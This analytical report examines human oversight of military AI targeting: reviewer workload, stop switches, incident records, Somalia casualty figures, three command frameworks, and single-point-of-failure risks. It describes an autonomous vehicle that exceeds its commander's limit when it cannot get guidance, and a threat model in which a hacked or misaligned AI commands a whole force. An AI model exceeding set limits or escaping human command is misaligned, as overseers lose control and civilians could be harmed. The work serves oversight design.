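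Alternatively, it could keep one reviewer per target and add five minutes to examine a recent photograph. The reviews would then take 250 hours and require 11 reviewers on duty. If the photograph revealed the building's new use in 8 cases out of 10, 2 wrong targets would pass. The second plan needs fewer people and catches more wrong targets, but it requires 1,000 recent photographs, which clouds or a shortage of satellites and drones may make impossible to get.

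NTI (2025), a report based on interviews with 32 experts, raised the possibility that keeping a person in the loop for nuclear decisions is necessary but insufficient, because AI and other new technologies can make the person's information less reliable. The report does not present this as a consensus.

### Stopping the system and working by hand

Staff who can switch a system off can prevent it from repeating an error. The switch is cheap, but it helps only if someone is watching the system, has the authority to switch it off and has another way to do the work.

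The last condition requires the most resources. If a headquarters without Maven could strike only a tenth as many targets, its commander would have a strong reason to keep a faulty system running. The army could not quickly replace the software with people, because targeting by hand needs a far larger staff. A staff that practised manual targeting one day in twenty would keep the skill but still work slowly, so it would also have to decide beforehand which targets to give up.

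An order to stop may also fail to arrive, for example because the enemy is jamming the radio. The brigade can guard against this by making every approval expire unless the commander renews it. But then the enemy can stop the battery from firing by jamming the renewals. That may be acceptable for strikes on buildings, which can usually wait, but it is much more dangerous when the battery is defending troops under attack.

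Armed forces can also decide in advance what should trigger a pause. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, objects that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly after grave harm to civilians. Stopping all use of the software after a strike that causes such harm could leave troops without protection. A narrower rule might stop strikes on buildings listed in the database used for that strike, but let staff keep using the software against launchers that are firing.

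### Monitoring and incident reporting

Monitoring addresses errors that nobody noticed at the time. For each strike, the staff would record what the software proposed, which version and sources it used, what people changed, and what turned out to be at the target. They would also record near misses, such as the halted operation against the Chinese ship. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wants all military uses of AI to leave an auditable record, partly so that investigators can find data an enemy has poisoned.

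Checking strikes takes many people because errors are rare. If 1% of strikes hit the wrong thing, 100 strikes will contain about one error, and if 2% do, they will contain about two. That difference is too small to tell the two rates apart confidently. Among 1,000 strikes, there would be about 10 errors or about 20, which is a much clearer difference. Checking that many at an hour each would take 1,000 hours, or 25 people working a 40-hour week.

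The Pentagon has been reducing this capacity. It cut civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work, according to Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. An assistant may help the remaining staff sort reports, but it cannot replace the lost records. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance, meaning reliable, controllable and lawful AI, one of its four pillars. Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum neither named an office to do this work nor directed money to it.

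#### What the figures from Somalia can establish

The lack of records makes it hard to tell whether AI has made targeting safer. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, has counted alleged US strikes in Somalia and the deaths they caused. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reproduces the Airwars figures for the two years before and after Maven's image recognition arrived there in December 2017.

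| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

If deaths per strike had not changed, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths would be expected from the increase in strikes alone, and the other 19 come from more deaths per strike.

Neither part can be attributed to AI, because President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" shortly before Maven arrived, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That conclusion is reasonable, but the same figures do not establish that Maven made things worse.

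### Three views of how people stay in charge

People can make some decisions during an operation and others beforehand. Three proposals divide these decisions differently.

#### Meaningful human control

Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that meaningful human control implies that people can make all moral decisions, meaning those that affect human values, and that machines make none. To do this, people need enough time, information and awareness of the situation. Someone with 86 seconds and an old record would not have meaningful control, and might take the blame for a badly designed system.

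Machines may still carry out moral decisions that people have already made. A guided torpedo does this when it hits the target its crew chose. Van Diggelen and colleagues expect that the best approach will be to settle as many moral decisions as possible in advance and use *realtime control* for last-minute adjustments.

Hepworth and colleagues object that human control, which they understand as direct oversight by a person who can intervene, sacrifices the benefits of autonomy. Such oversight can require a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam or attack, and it slows down a system that armed forces bought for its speed.

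Van Diggelen and colleagues also count decisions made in advance, so their version does not always need a link. But this makes it harder to say when a machine is only carrying out a decision. An uncrewed boat with orders to attack any vessel it classifies as a threat is applying a human decision, but it also decides which vessels are threats. Van Diggelen and colleagues concede that no clear boundary exists and leave such cases to expert judgement.

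#### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues would treat the machine more like a subordinate officer. They start from *mission command*, a practice in which many Western armies tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them work out how. The commander states an intent and sets limits, and the machine acts on its own within them. People remain accountable through the chain of command.

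Their fictional example is an uncrewed vehicle that takes an unconscious soldier to hospital. It offers the commander three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one, and a slow, well-hidden one. The commander chooses the second, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. When its wheels raise too much dust, the vehicle slows down. This adds 2–3% to the journey time, which is within its limits. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message asking for guidance, the message fails, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves it afterwards.

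One objection is that the vehicle exceeded its limit when nobody could stop it. Hepworth and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have not defined or measured a machine's understanding of its mission, although the arrangement depends on the machine interpreting the commander's intent correctly.

Hepworth and colleagues would reply that a good human driver would have done the same, and that waiting by the tree could have killed the soldier. Testers would also have certified the vehicle for such missions beforehand. This reply is persuasive for an ambulance, where a wrong guess mostly wastes time, but much less so for a weapon. If a battery loses contact with its commander, holding fire is usually safer for civilians, although not always for the troops the battery protects. Hepworth and colleagues nevertheless want to extend the concept to all military AI.

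#### Synthesized Command and Control

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* that human approval at the last step comes too late. By then, software may have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving a person only a narrow set of options. Requiring approval at every step would sacrifice the software's speed. They would therefore build the commander's intent and the rules of engagement into the software so that they shape every decision.

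One proposal describes an agent's behaviour as a spectrum, A(ƒ). Low frequencies represent what changes slowly, such as the commander's intent, and high frequencies represent quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(ƒ), strengthens or weakens each frequency, as an audio equaliser does, to produce the system's actual behaviour, S(ƒ). For the brigade, W might keep the rule against striking schools at full strength and suppress sudden changes of target when civilians are near.

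The model is still an outline. Annett and Giordano plan to use fuzzy logic, which can represent degrees between full control and none, but they give no worked example of turning an order such as "keep the road open for civilians" into numbers. Their text also defines S(ƒ) as the resulting behaviour, while their diagram defines it as the supervisory constraints.

The most serious objection is that a mistake in the translation would affect every decision the system makes, and few people would be in a position to notice it. The version of the proposal in *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) partly addresses this by requiring human checkpoints when an operation escalates past set thresholds, keeping decision logs that auditors can examine, and involving people more deeply in high-risk missions. These safeguards make the proposal safer, but they also bring back some of the delays it was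 meant to avoid, and someone still has to choose the thresholds.

All three proposals rely heavily on decisions that people make in advance. They differ most when events depart from the plan. Under human control a person can intervene, under human command the machine acts on its understanding of the intent, and under Synthesized Command and Control the built-in weights adjust the machine's behaviour.

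### When the chain of command becomes a single point of failure

The safeguards discussed so far mostly address unintentional mistakes. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) considers what happens if someone or something takes over the command.

In a human army, an order such as "take this island" passes down through many officers, who break it into smaller orders. Nearly all obey, but each can question an order, delay it, or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful, so a corrupt order from the top may not reach the whole force. People can also refuse to act on a machine's report. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false and did not pass it on.

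Automation removes people who might hesitate to carry out an order. One pilot can already direct several autonomous drones in place of human wingmen. Next, a lead drone might receive an order to suppress the air defences in a sector and direct the rest of the swarm. If machines also replaced the officers above the swarm, one person could eventually command the whole force through software that always obeys.

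If ten battalion commanders each have a one-in-five chance of refusing an unlawful order and decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). Ten copies of the same AI agent would probably all obey or all refuse.

Torges identifies three ways such a force could be put to catastrophic use. An enemy could hack the system at the top, an insider could use it to stage a coup, or the AI could be misaligned, pursuing goals its owners did not intend. The danger grows even while some officers remain, because it depends on how few people or machines control a decisive share of the force.

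Human refusal is an unreliable safeguard, since soldiers have often obeyed unlawful orders. Designers might build machines that refuse such orders more consistently than people do, but they would have to choose to build in that capacity, which human soldiers already have to some degree.

#### Safeguards from nuclear command

Countries with nuclear weapons have long had to manage overwhelming force in the hands of a few people. Torges takes three kinds of safeguard from their experience.

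With **authenticated orders**, the force acts only on orders that carry a valid cryptographic code. This stops an outsider from forging orders, but it doesn't stop a real commander from giving a bad one. It can also block genuine orders if a unit lacks the current codes, which is a risk when equipment arrives late, as it did for the Patriot battery in Kuwait.

**Containment** means that no single person or machine can reach more than part of the force, and that the parts do not all share one weakness. It slows coordination and gives the army more systems to test and maintain. In May 2026 the Pentagon went from one supplier of advanced AI on its most secret networks to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. That could help if different units used different models, but not if an attacker could reach all the models through one shared platform.

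**Requiring more than one party to commit force** means that two people must agree before the force acts, or that units lower in the chain of command may refuse on narrow grounds such as legality. Of the three safeguards, only this one checks a genuine order from the top. It slows the decision, the second person may be out of reach, and a second person who reads the same false report adds little protection. If machines can refuse orders, an enemy may learn how to make them refuse lawful ones.

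Nuclear launch decisions are extremely rare, but a conventional war can involve a thousand strikes in a day. Requiring two people to review every strike would double the reviewing work, so the two-person rule is better suited to large, unusual decisions, such as sending a whole drone force across a border.

Torges expects commanders to accept the first two safeguards readily because they protect a commander's control against hackers and faulty machines. The third restricts the commander, who usually has to agree to it. A commander may also oppose it for honest reasons, since troops can die while the second person decides. Political leaders could impose the rule on their generals, but that would not cover orders from the political leaders themselves.
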